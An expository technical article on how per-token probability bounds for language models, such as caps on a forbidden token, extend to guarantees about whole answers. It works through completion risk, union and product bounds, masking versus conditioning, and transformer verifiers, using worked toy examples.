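# From per-token probability bounds to guarantees about whole generated texts

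## How a next-token distribution becomes a distribution over texts

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. To generate text, a program runs the network to get a probability for every possible next piece of text, draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process on the longer text. Chatbots and coding assistants produce their answers this way.

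Formal verification means proving statements about programs instead of testing the programs on examples. For a language model, a verifier can sometimes prove a statement about a single prediction, for instance that a certain next word has a probability below 1%. But people who deploy a model usually want to limit the probability that a whole answer, hundreds of words long, leaks a phone number or contains an insecure line of code. Getting from one to the other takes only elementary probability, but several of the quantities involved are easy to mix up.

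### From logits to a sampled token

A token is a piece of text that can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. Byte-pair encoding, the most common way to split text into tokens, starts from single characters and merges neighbours according to a fixed list of rules. Under the rules of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, "thanks" is one token. A current vocabulary holds about 150,000 tokens.

The input to a prediction is the context, meaning the prompt plus every token generated so far. One run of the network on one context is a forward pass. It yields a number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If z(t) is the logit of token t in context c, then

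p(t | c) = exp(z(t)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution for the context c.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens, "ask", "dial" and "4417", where 4417 is Ann's private extension. A user asks how to reach Ann, and the logits for the next token are 4.5, 2.3 and 0. Their exponentials are roughly 90, 10 and 1, which sum to 101, so the model picks "ask" with probability 0.89, "dial" with 0.10 and "4417" with 0.01.

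A plain softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, because an exponential is never zero. Operators often adjust the distribution before they sample from it. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "4417" falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales. These settings are part of the system being studied, so a bound proved for one setting need not hold for another. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports sampling answers to the same prompt at two temperatures and finding no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

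### The tree of continuations

The probability of a text follows from the chain rule of probability. For a text of T tokens t₁, t₂, …, t_T,

P(t₁ … t_T | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) · p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) · … · p(t_T | prompt, t₁, …, t_T₋₁).

Each factor comes from a different next-token distribution, because each token lengthens the context. To see what that does, let the toy model write answers of exactly three tokens, and let its predictions depend only on the last token. (Real models use the whole context, which makes matters worse, not better.)

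| Context | "ask" | "dial" | "4417" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone, or ending in "ask" | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Ending in "dial" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

A number must follow "dial", and 4417 is the only number this model can produce. The answer "ask dial 4417" therefore has probability 0.89 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.0534.

All possible answers form a tree with the prompt as its root. Three branches leave the root, one per token, each labelled with that token's probability. Three more leave the end of each branch, and after three steps there are 27 leaves, one for each complete answer. The probability that generation passes through a given point is the product of the labels on the path from the root to that point. Each point's probability is divided entirely among the branches leaving it, so the probabilities of the 27 leaves add up to 1. Nazeri and colleagues use the same kind of tree for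 real models, where its size is a problem. With 150,000 tokens, three-token answers already give more than 10¹⁵ leaves.

Real answers also vary in length. The vocabulary includes an end-of-text token, and generation stops when the model draws it. Even if each next-token distribution sums to 1, the probabilities of all finite texts can sum to less than 1, because some probability can go to texts that never end. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) examines this problem. A cap on the length T prevents it, and operators nearly always set one.

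### One token, one text, a set of texts

In the toy model, the probability of one token in one context is a single entry in the table, such as 0.01 for "4417" after the prompt. The probability of one exact text is a product of such entries, such as 0.0534 for "ask dial 4417". A safety requirement normally concerns the probability of a set of texts, called an event. For example, the event "the answer contains 4417" covers 19 of the 27 leaves, and its probability is the sum of those leaves' probabilities.

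Copying a passage is an event that includes near-copies as well as the exact text, so the probability of the exact text alone can miss most of the risk. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model continued it word for word with probability 0.1431. Two other continuations differed only slightly from the book and had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671. All three matter for copying, so the risk is at least 0.3579. For some other passages, the exact text had zero probability while its near-copies had a combined probability of over 0.85.

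The probability of a known text also takes less computation than the probability of an event. One forward pass over the text gives every factor in the product, whereas an event can contain too many texts to score one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for example, a 50-token passage has more than 10¹² variants that differ from it in at most two places. Sampling avoids the enumeration but is slow for rare events. According to Cooper and colleagues, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples when the true probability is 0.001.

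Even an exact text, in the sense of the characters on the screen, corresponds to a set of token sequences. A model can write "thanks" as a single token or as "tha", "n" and "ks". Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, count hundreds of token sequences for the string "Hello, world". The string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences. So a proof that the token "4417" is improbable doesn't rule out the model writing the same digits as "44" and "17". Real vocabularies have many of these alternative spellings, though the toy vocabulary has none.

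Someone also has to decide which texts belong to the event. Verification methods use an oracle for this, a procedure that labels a text as acceptable or not, such as a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Any guarantee is relative to those labels. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *BEAVER* that this applies to their own verifier, which explores the tree of answers, and point out that harmfulness has no complete formal definition.

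A violation is persistent when no later token can undo it, so a checker can detect it before the text is finished. An answer that has printed "4417" remains a leak whatever follows, whereas a missing disclaimer may still appear in the last line. In verification, requirements whose violations are all persistent are called safety properties. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) traces this notion to Lamport (1977) and to Alpern and Schneider (1985).

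### Completion risk

Halfway through an answer, the useful number is the probability that things will end badly from here. Write V(c) for this completion risk: the probability, starting from context c and sampling as the model normally samples, that the finished text will violate the requirement. For a finished text V is 1 if the text violates the requirement and 0 if it does not. For every other context,

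V(c) = Σₜ p(t | c) · V(c followed by t).

The risk now is the average of the risks one token later, weighted by each token's probability. If t can be the end-of-text token, the formula needs no separate term for stopping.

The recursion runs backwards through the tree. With one token left to write, the risk is just the probability of "4417": 0.60 if the context ends in "dial", 0.01 if it ends in "ask". With two tokens left, after a first "ask",

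V = 0.89 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0789,

and after a first "dial",

V = 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 1 = 0.663.

After a first "4417" the risk is 1, since the violation is persistent. One more averaging step gives the risk at the root:

V(prompt) = 0.89 × 0.0789 + 0.10 × 0.663 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.147.

Summing the leaves directly gives the same result. The eight answers without "4417" have a total probability of 0.853, which leaves 0.147 for the 19 that leak it. So the completion risk at the root is the sequence-level quantity that a deployer wants, and the recursion adds up the leaves without listing them one by one. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for any numerical score of a finished text, of which a yes-or-no violation is a special case.

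Most of the 0.147 comes from later tokens. The first token leaks with probability 0.01, while the second and third each add almost 0.07. The choice that matters most is drawing "dial", which discloses nothing itself but raises the completion risk from 0.147 to 0.663. Averaged over all possible draws, though, the risk stays the same, because the recursion makes the current value the mean of the possible next values. A process with this property is called a martingale. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) uses this property, tracking the probability of a safe ending, 1 − V, and steering the model away from tokens that lower that probability too much.

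A closed formula for V exists only in very regular cases. In an example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), three tokens are equally likely in every context and one of them is forbidden. A text with no forbidden token so far and k tokens still to come has completion risk 1 − (2/3)ᵏ, which is 0.70 for k = 3 and 0.98 for k = 10.

For a real model, computing V exactly is impractical because it depends on every possible continuation, so practitioners train a second model to estimate it. These estimates are useful, but they aren't a proof, and small errors in them can build up. Rohatgi and colleagues show this using the example with three equally likely tokens. They inflate the estimated chance of a clean ending by a small factor whenever the latest token is one particular harmless token, then use the estimates to guide sampling token by token. The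 distance between the resulting distribution over texts and the correct one grows at least as fast as the square root of the length, until it reaches a constant.

### Which contexts a bound covers

A per-token bound is a proved limit ε on some probability in a next-token distribution. Each context has its own next-token distribution, so every bound applies to some set of contexts, even if that set is not stated. The set may be a single context, every context in some region, or all contexts. The guarantee for the whole text depends on this set at least as much as on ε.

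In the toy model, the probability of 4417 is at most 0.01 immediately after the prompt. If that limit held in every context, the union bound would cap the probability of a leak at 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The actual probability is 0.147, because the limit fails after "dial". The smallest limit that holds in every context before a leak is 0.60, which gives a vacuous bound of 3 × 0.60 = 1.8.

Making ε smaller at the prompt does not fix this. Suppose the operator uses top-k sampling with k = 2. After the prompt, "4417" is the least probable of the three tokens, so top-k sampling removes it and a verifier could prove a bound of ε = 0. After "dial", however, "4417" is the most probable token, so it is kept. The probability of a leak somewhere in the answer is still about 0.128.

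Bounds over a region of contexts are harder to interpret. Suppose a verifier proves the limit of 0.01 for all contexts that do not end in "dial". Before any leak, the toy model can face seven different contexts, and this region contains four of them, including the prompt. But the first token takes the model outside the region with probability 0.10, and the proof gives no bound there. The usefulness of such a bound therefore depends on whether sampling can leave the verified region, and how often. A region made up of prompts, such as one question and its close rewordings, is a poor choice for this reason. The first generated token turns the prompt into a longer context, which usually lies outside the region, so the bound covers the first token for many prompts but usually not the second.

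A guarantee over whole texts needs a bound in every context that the model's own sampling can produce, or else a limit on how often sampling reaches contexts where the bound doesn't hold. Methods that build the bound into the sampling procedure can enforce it in every context. For example, *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a procedure that adjusts each next-token distribution to keep it close to that of a safer model, and its proof for whole texts relies on the constraint holding "for every possible prefix". A verifier that examines a finished network cannot adjust the distributions, so it must either cover every context that sampling can produce or account for the ones it leaves out.

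## One forbidden word: the union bound over a long answer

The simplest per-token bound concerns a single forbidden token. Suppose answers are at most T tokens long, and a verifier has proved that this token has probability at most ε in every context the model's own sampling can produce. Then the token appears in an answer with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is at most Tε.

### From one step to T steps

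Call a text clean if it doesn't contain the forbidden token, and let S(t) be the probability that the first t tokens are clean. Before the model has written anything, S(0) = 1. To write t clean tokens, the model must write t − 1 clean tokens and then draw one more. Whatever those t − 1 tokens were, the cap holds in the resulting context, so the next token is clean with probability at least 1 − ε. Therefore

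S(t) ≥ (1 − ε) · S(t − 1).

Repeating this step T times gives S(T) ≥ (1 − ε)ᵀ, so the forbidden token appears with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is the product bound. The union bound has a shorter derivation. The token has probability at most ε at each of T positions, so the probability that it appears in at least one of them is at most the sum, Tε. The union bound is slightly weaker, but it exceeds the product bound by at most (Tε)²/2.

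The derivation of the product bound doesn't assume that the steps are independent, although the bound has the same form as the formula for T independent coin tosses. Suppose the first token decides whether the answer will be in English or French, and the forbidden token has probability ε at every later step in English and 0 in French. The later steps are far from independent, because they all depend on the first token. But the forbidden token's probability is still at most ε in every context, so the bound holds.

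A cap on the average probability at each position is not enough for the product bound. Suppose that in two-token answers the first token is the forbidden one half the time, and the second is the forbidden one exactly when the first is not. The forbidden token then has an overall probability of 0.5 at each position. The product formula puts the chance that an answer contains it at no more than 0.75, but every answer contains it. The formula fails because the forbidden token's probability after a clean first token is 1, not 0.5. The union bound needs only the overall probability at each position, so it correctly gives 2 × 0.5 = 1.

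Length has a large effect on both bounds:

| Length T | ε = 10⁻⁴, product bound | ε = 10⁻⁴, union bound | ε = 10⁻⁶, product bound | ε = 10⁻⁶, union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.52% | 10% | 0.09995% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 100% (vacuous) | 0.995% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | over 100% (vacuous) | 9.52% | 10% |

If the forbidden token has probability at most ε = 1/10,000 at each step, the union bound limits its chance of appearing in a 100-token answer to 1%, which is a usable guarantee. At 10,000 tokens the union bound reaches 1, so it rules nothing out, and the product bound allows the token to appear in nearly two thirds of answers. Making ε a hundred times smaller gives the same guarantee for answers a hundred times longer.

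### Working backwards from an acceptable risk

An operator would normally start with an acceptable risk and calculate the cap from it. A risk of one in a million over 100,000 tokens requires ε = 10⁻⁶ / 10⁵ = 10⁻¹¹. In a context where one other token takes nearly all the probability, the forbidden token's logit must be about 25.3 below that token's. In the toy model, the gap between "ask" and "4417" after the prompt was 4.5. Sampling at temperature 2 would halve the required gap and raise the probability from 10⁻¹¹ to about 3 in a million, so the operator also has to fix the temperature.

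Testing can't establish a cap this small. One forward pass gives the forbidden token's exact probability in one context, but the cap has to hold in every context, and a tester can only sample some. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies the related problem of estimating how likely a random input is to make a given token the model's top choice. When that probability is far below 1/n, a test on n random inputs will almost always find none that do, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

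The union bound applies across answers as well as within one, so N answers of T tokens count as NT tokens. This matters when a model has many users. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If a billion users each received one answer a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of containing the forbidden token, about 1,000 answers a day would contain it. To keep the chance of any such answer in a day at one in a million, with answers of 100,000 tokens, the per-token cap would have to be 10⁻²⁰.

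Counting tokens directly gives a similar result. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, puts the traffic through Google's programming interface at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. Much of that is presumably input from users. If a tenth of the total were generated text, a cap of 10⁻¹¹ would still allow an average of 46 forbidden tokens a day.

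The usual cap on the risk at each step is the total permitted failure probability δ divided by the number of steps T. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring the risks of AI systems over time, also divides δ among three components of risk, so each component gets δ/(3T) at each step, less a margin for errors in the estimates. It notes that an even split is easy to implement but may be inefficient. The union bound gives the same guarantee for any set of caps that adds up to δ, so an operator can allow more risk at the few steps where the forbidden token is hard to avoid.

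### When the bound is tight

The product bound is exact when the forbidden token has probability ε in every clean context. In the example with three equally likely tokens, one of them forbidden, the completion risk over k tokens is 1 − (2/3)ᵏ, which is the product bound with ε = 1/3. The bound is also exact for a model that gives the forbidden token the same small probability at every step.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proves a lower bound on the probability of failure. If, at every step where an answer is still acceptable, the next token has probability at least ε of ruining it, then an answer of T tokens fails with probability at least 1 − e^(−εT). For ε = 10⁻⁶ and a million tokens, this probability is at least 63%. For any fixed ε above zero, it approaches 1 as the answer gets longer. The well-known argument that long answers must eventually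 go wrong depends on a per-token lower bound of this kind. If the lower and upper bounds on the per-token probability are close together, a better analysis cannot improve the guarantee much.

Real text is often far from this case. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token letter, and the forbidden token is a private phone extension. The extension has probability 10⁻⁴ after "you can reach Ann on", and 10⁻⁹ everywhere else. A uniform cap has to cover the worst position, so ε is 10⁻⁴ and the union bound is 10%. The actual risk is about 0.01%, roughly a thousand times lower.

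### Averaging over the contexts that occur

There is an exact formula behind both bounds. The forbidden token can make its first appearance at only one position, so the probabilities of a first appearance at step 1, at step 2 and so on add up without any double counting:

P(violation within T tokens) = S(0) · h(1) + S(1) · h(2) + … + S(T − 1) · h(T).

Here h(t) is the probability that token t is the forbidden one, given that the text so far is clean. Statisticians call S the survival probability and h the hazard. For the toy model, the sum is 0.147, which matches the recursion.

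Each hazard is an average over the contexts that are still free of the forbidden token, weighted by how often sampling reaches them. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the same two quantities for speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a predictor that needs little compute draft several tokens for the main model to accept or reject. In one of its examples, the draft begins with *a* or *b* equally often, and the main model always accepts *a* but accepts *b* only half the time. Three quarters of drafts survive the first check, and two thirds of those begin with *a*. The hazard at the second position therefore has to give *a* twice the weight of *b*, even though the predictor proposes both equally often.

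So a verifier can prove a separate cap ε(c) for each context c instead of one cap for all contexts. Add up the caps for the contexts an answer passes through, and the risk is at most the average of this sum over sampled answers. This bound can be small even if a few contexts have high caps, provided sampling rarely reaches them. In the toy model, the worst cap, 0.60 after "dial", gave a vacuous bound, but averaging the sums over sampled answers, with each sum stopping at the first leak, gives the true risk.

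Averaging also helps when answers vary in length. Under a uniform cap, the average risk per answer is at most ε times the average length, even if the limit T is much higher. With ε = 10⁻⁶, a limit of 100,000 tokens and an average length of 500, this bound is 0.05%, compared with 9.52% for an answer that runs to the limit.

This requires knowing how often each context occurs. These frequencies are easy to estimate from samples, but the result is then a statistical statement instead of a proof, and the samples can miss rare contexts with a high risk. For example, a context that occurs once in ten million answers and makes the forbidden token certain adds 10⁻⁷ to the risk, but a tester who samples a million answers will probably never see it.

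Some safety monitors apply the product formula to learned per-token hazards. The detector in *TRACE* (2026) reads a response as the model writes it and gives each token i a hazard qᵢ. It reports a running risk of 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₜ), and the operator can stop generation when this crosses a threshold. The training labels cover only whole responses, so the hazards are estimates, and a crossing doesn't show exactly where the harm began. Length is a problem here too, since a detector that gave every token of a harmless 10,000-token answer a hazard of 10⁻⁴ would report a risk of 63% by the end.

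### Masking: a cap of zero

When ε is exactly 0, the product bound is 1 − 1ᵀ = 0, and the length of the answer no longer matters. Training alone doesn't make ε 0. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that fine-tuning never makes a softmax probability exactly zero, so any text that was possible before fine-tuning remains possible afterwards. Fine-tuning on examples without the word "bad" therefore makes the word rarer but never impossible.

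Masking does rule out the forbidden token. At every step, the program that runs the model sets the token's logit to minus infinity before applying the softmax, which gives it a probability of zero and rescales the other probabilities. A mask works in every context, unlike top-k sampling, which removed "4417" after the prompt but kept it after "dial". The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights.

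Constrained decoding extends the same idea from single tokens to whole grammars. A parser keeps track of the text so far and blocks every token that could not legally continue it. Developers use this to make models produce valid JSON (a common data format) or database queries that parse. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that if such a procedure finishes a text with an end-of-text token, the text obeys the grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that this guarantee is a property of the decoding procedure and does not ensure that the text will finish or that its meaning is right. For example, an answer can reach the length limit with a bracket still open, and a query that parses can delete the wrong table.

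### What masking does to the rest of the text

An operator who bans a word usually wants everything else to stay the same. The natural target is therefore the model's distribution conditioned on the text not containing that word. Conditioning removes every text that contains the word and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so if one allowed text was twice as probable as another before the ban, it still is afterwards.

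Masking step by step produces a different distribution from conditioning on the whole answer. In the toy model, masking "4417" leaves "dial" as the first token with probability 0.10 / 0.99, or 10.1%. But most answers that begin with "dial" go on to leak the extension, so among answers that never leak it, only 3.9% begin that way. The mask acts too late, after the model has headed towards the forbidden word. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the banned word is "malaria". The conditioned distribution would make sentences about mosquitoes spreading disease less likely from the start. A mask lets the model begin such a sentence as often as before, then makes it finish with some other word.

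*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a much larger distortion. A model writes five binary digits, with every string equally likely, and the rule allows only 00000 and strings that begin with 1. That makes 17 valid strings, so each should have probability 1/17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

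The size of the distortion follows from a formula in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026). At each step, the model gives some total probability to the allowed tokens. Masking divides the probability of a valid text by the product of these totals. For 00000 the totals are 1, ½, ½, ½ and ½, so its probability grows by a factor of 16, from 1/32 to 1/2. For a string that begins with 1, every token is allowed at every step, so its probability stays at 1/32.

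How much the difference between masking and conditioning matters depends on how often the unmasked model breaks the rule. Both methods leave every valid text at least as probable as it was, and both redistribute the same total probability, the V(prompt) that the unmasked model gave to invalid texts. The probabilities they give any event therefore differ by at most V(prompt). If the unmasked model would write the forbidden word in one answer in a million, the difference is at most one in a million. It can become serious when the unmasked model would rarely follow the rule.

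Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured how far the masked distribution is from the conditioned one in such cases. They had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, write strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep. Without a mask, the model wrote a valid string about once in ten million attempts. The largest difference in the probability the two distributions gave any event was 0.996, where 1 would mean no overlap. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, this difference ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

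Nie and colleagues also prove that masking is exact at a given step only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid ending, which here is 1 − V(c followed by t). Multiplying each token's probability by this chance and rescaling gives exactly the conditioned distribution, so masking leaves out only the completion risk. But for general grammars, computing that risk exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a hard combinatorial problem, even when the language model is trivial.

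Kim and colleagues prove a more general limit. They assume that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. They consider a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions. The conditioned distribution then contains only solvable puzzles. If some model could write token by token from exactly this distribution, with a reasonable amount of computation per token, anyone could quickly test whether a puzzle has a solution by checking whether the model gives it a nonzero probability as the start of a text. No such fast test exists if P ≠ NP.

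The theorem shows that at least one combination of model and rule has this difficulty, so no method can work for every combination. It doesn't show that banning a single word is one of the hard cases. For that case, Kim and colleagues say only that they know of no exact method for neural models and doubt that one exists. An exact method exists for models that look back only a fixed number of tokens. The toy model is one of these, so its 3.9% was easy to work out.

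One exact method, which works for any model and any rule that a program can check, is to generate whole answers and discard them until one follows the rule. On average this takes 1 / (1 − V) attempts, where V is the completion risk at the prompt. That is 1.17 attempts for the toy model, about ten million for the bracket strings, and about 22,000 for answers of 100,000 tokens that meet a cap of 10⁻⁴ at every step. Kim and colleagues reduce the number by first training the model to follow the rule more often and then discarding the remaining failures, which keeps the guarantee but shifts the distribution a little.

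Özgü and colleagues keep the mask and correct its bias with a small trained model that estimates each allowed token's chance of leading to a valid ending. On average over their test grammars, their full versions cut the divergence from the conditioned distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. Another method, which corrects the bias by repeated sampling, took up to 20 times as long. Because the correction only reweights tokens that the mask allows, an error in it can skew the text but can't make it violate the grammar.

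### Harms made of ordinary words

Few harms depend on one word. Suppose a stranger asks a model about Ann, and it answers, "Ann lives alone and leaves the back door open at night." The harm comes from the combination of words, each of which is common and harmless by itself. A model that could never write "door" or "open" would be useless.

The mathematics survives this, because the derivation used only the event that a clean text stops being clean. It works for any persistent violation, and Nazeri and colleagues treat a list of forbidden tokens as just one special case. For the general case, the cap becomes a limit on the probability that the next token completes a violation. In every clean context c that sampling can produce,

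Σₜ p(t | c) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the tokens t for which the oracle labels c followed by t as a violation. With this cap, the product bound, the union bound and the first-violation sum all hold as before. The new cap also deals with alternative spellings. If the model writes "44", then "17" is the token that completes the leak of Ann's extension, and it counts towards the sum.

A cap of this kind is much harder to establish because the dangerous tokens change with the context, whereas for one forbidden word the verifier checks the same entry of the next-token distribution every time. "Open" completes a violation after "Ann lives alone and leaves the back door" and almost nowhere else, so the verifier may have to consult the oracle about each of 150,000 possible next tokens in every context. Bounding each token separately also isn't enough, because 200 dangerous tokens with probability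 10⁻⁴ each add up to 2%.

Masking depends on the oracle in the same way. Suppose that after "leaves the back door" the model gives "open" a probability of 0.90, "unlocked" 0.05 and "locked" 0.05. If the oracle flags "open" but misses "unlocked", the mask removes "open" and rescaling raises the probability of "unlocked" from 0.05 to 0.50. The formal guarantee holds because the oracle detects no violation, but in half of these cases a stranger still learns that the door isn't locked.

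Requirements to include something need a different mask. If every answer must carry a disclaimer, the only token that can complete a violation is an end-of-text token drawn while the disclaimer is still missing. Kim and colleagues discuss a rule of this kind, that each text must contain the word "good". A program can enforce it by blocking the end-of-text token until "good" has appeared. In their experiment, this matched the conditioned distribution poorly, because the mask does little to make the word appear early and the texts therefore tend to run long. A length limit also breaks the guarantee, since an answer can reach T tokens without the word and be cut off there despite the mask.

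## Transformer verifiers: bounds over a region of prompts

Masking a forbidden token during sampling caps its probability. An operator who doesn't change the sampling needs a proof about the network to bound that probability. Several research groups build verifiers for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. These verifiers prove bounds that hold for every input in a region. The bounds are hard to extend to generated text because the region contains only prompts, and once the model draws a token, its input includes that token and falls outside the region.

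### What a region contains

A transformer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). A prompt of n tokens is therefore a point in a space with n × 768 dimensions, and a verifier can compute bounds that hold across a region of that space. The region is usually a ball, which contains every point reached by moving the chosen embeddings a distance of at most r. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) moves the embedding of one word in a sentence this way. A region can also be a list of permitted substitutions, such as synonyms.

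Most transformer verifiers deal with classifiers and prove that the original class keeps the highest score for every input in the region. For a language model, the corresponding statement is a per-token bound, p(forbidden token | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x in the region.

A ball in embedding space may contain very few real prompts. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A ball that small contains a single real prompt, so for a model that accepts only text, the proof covers just one possible input, which a single forward pass could check. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that it doesn't arise for continuous inputs such as audio.

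Lists of word substitutions contain only real prompts, but the number of prompts grows quickly with the number of words that can be replaced. Five words with ten options each give 100,000 prompts, few enough to run the model on every one and get the exact first-token probabilities without a verifier. Twenty such words give 10²⁰ prompts, which is too many to run.

### From embeddings to logits

The standard method is bound propagation. The verifier starts with limits on each input number and works forward through the network, deriving limits on each intermediate number from the limits on earlier ones.

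Intervals alone lose too much information. If x lies in [1, 2], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], although it is always 0. Many verifiers therefore bound each intermediate number above and below by linear functions of the input, so that terms can cancel. CROWN, a widely used framework, works this way. Multiplying by fixed weights and adding causes no loss, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

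Attention is harder to bound. An attention head computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position it can attend to. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Both the multiplication and the softmax need approximate bounds.

For the multiplication, suppose a query entry q lies in [1, 2] and a key entry k lies in [−1, 3]. The linear functions 3q + k − 3 and −q + 2k + 2 are both upper bounds on the product qk over this region, and which one is tighter depends on the input. At q = 1 and k = 3, the product is 3, and the first function gives 3 while the second gives 7. At q = 2 and k = −1, the product is −2, and the first function gives 2 while the second gives −2.

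The softmax in attention runs over positions in the context. Suppose a head attends to two positions whose scores each lie in [0, 1]. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If the values are 10 and 12, the weighted average lies between 10.5 and 11.5. If a verifier doesn't account for the weights adding up to 1, it gets a range from 5.9 to 16.1, and the extra width carries into its bounds for every later layer.

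A feed-forward layer follows, often built from ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero. The verifier bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines. It then repeats the procedure for the next block, and the bounds usually get looser with each block. After the last block, it has an interval for every logit.

### From logits to a probability

The softmax at the output runs over the vocabulary. Nothing comes after it, so the verifier needs only one number, the highest probability the forbidden token can have. That probability is highest when the forbidden logit is at the top of its interval and all the others are at the bottom. If the forbidden logit is at most u and every other logit j is at least l(j), then

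p(forbidden) ≤ exp(u) / (exp(u) + Σⱼ exp(l(j))).

Suppose the forbidden logit lies in [−6, −5] and the model has two other tokens, with logits in [1, 2] and [0, 1]. The bound is

e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.0067 / 3.7250 ≈ 0.0018.

The same reasoning with the ends swapped gives a minimum of about 0.00025. At temperature 2, the maximum rises to 0.03.

The formula assumes that the logits can move independently. If the three logits in the example always rise and fall by the same amount, the probability stays at 0.00067, and the bound of 0.0018 is almost three times the true value. A verifier can get a tighter bound by bounding the differences between logits directly.

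Wide intervals quickly make the bound useless. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that if no interval is wider than Δ, a softmax output can't exceed e^Δ times its value at the midpoints. That factor is 2.7 for the intervals above and 22,000 for intervals of width 10. Widening the three intervals to width 10 around the same midpoints raises the bound from 0.0018 to 0.94.

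Verifiers for classifiers can usually skip this last step, because the largest logit determines the class. Sampling depends on the probabilities themselves, so a guarantee about sampled text requires it.

### What the verifiers have certified

In the influential paper *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) derived curved bounds for the whole softmax and drew a straight line only once, at the end. Earlier verifiers split the softmax into exponentials and a division and replaced each part with straight lines, so the errors accumulated. Wei and colleagues tested their bounds on small attention networks that recognise handwritten digits and on a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

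Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute an exact bound for the softmax step. Given an interval for each attention score and a fixed value for each position, they prove that the weighted average is lowest when every score is at one end of its interval. After sorting the positions by value, the verifier needs to check only one more combination than there are positions, so 49 positions require 50 checks instead of 2⁴⁹. No valid bound based only on these intervals and values can be tighter.

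The certified rate is the share of test inputs for which the verifier proves that no change up to size r alters the class:

| Task | Size of change r | Earlier bounds | New bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: ten digits, largest model | 6/256 | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| Wei and colleagues: film reviews | 0.16 | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi: digits 0 and 1 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
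| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi: ten digits | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi: ten types of clothing | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

The rates aren't directly comparable across rows, since the models differ and the two digit rates for Vertex-Softmax count only images the model classified correctly. The new method gains a lot when telling 0 from 1, but still certifies almost nothing at the same radius with ten digits. Certification also gets harder with more positions. In synthetic attention problems, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified 18% of cases with 4 positions, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Their image models all have a single transformer block. Their reported rates come from floating-point arithmetic, while the proofs assume exact real numbers.

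Liu and colleagues combine the two linear upper bounds on each product of a query and a key, such as 3q + k − 3 and −q + 2k + 2 above. The smaller of the two is the better bound, but it isn't linear. They rewrite it with a ReLU, which lets them reuse established techniques. The result is a weighted mix of the two bounds, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

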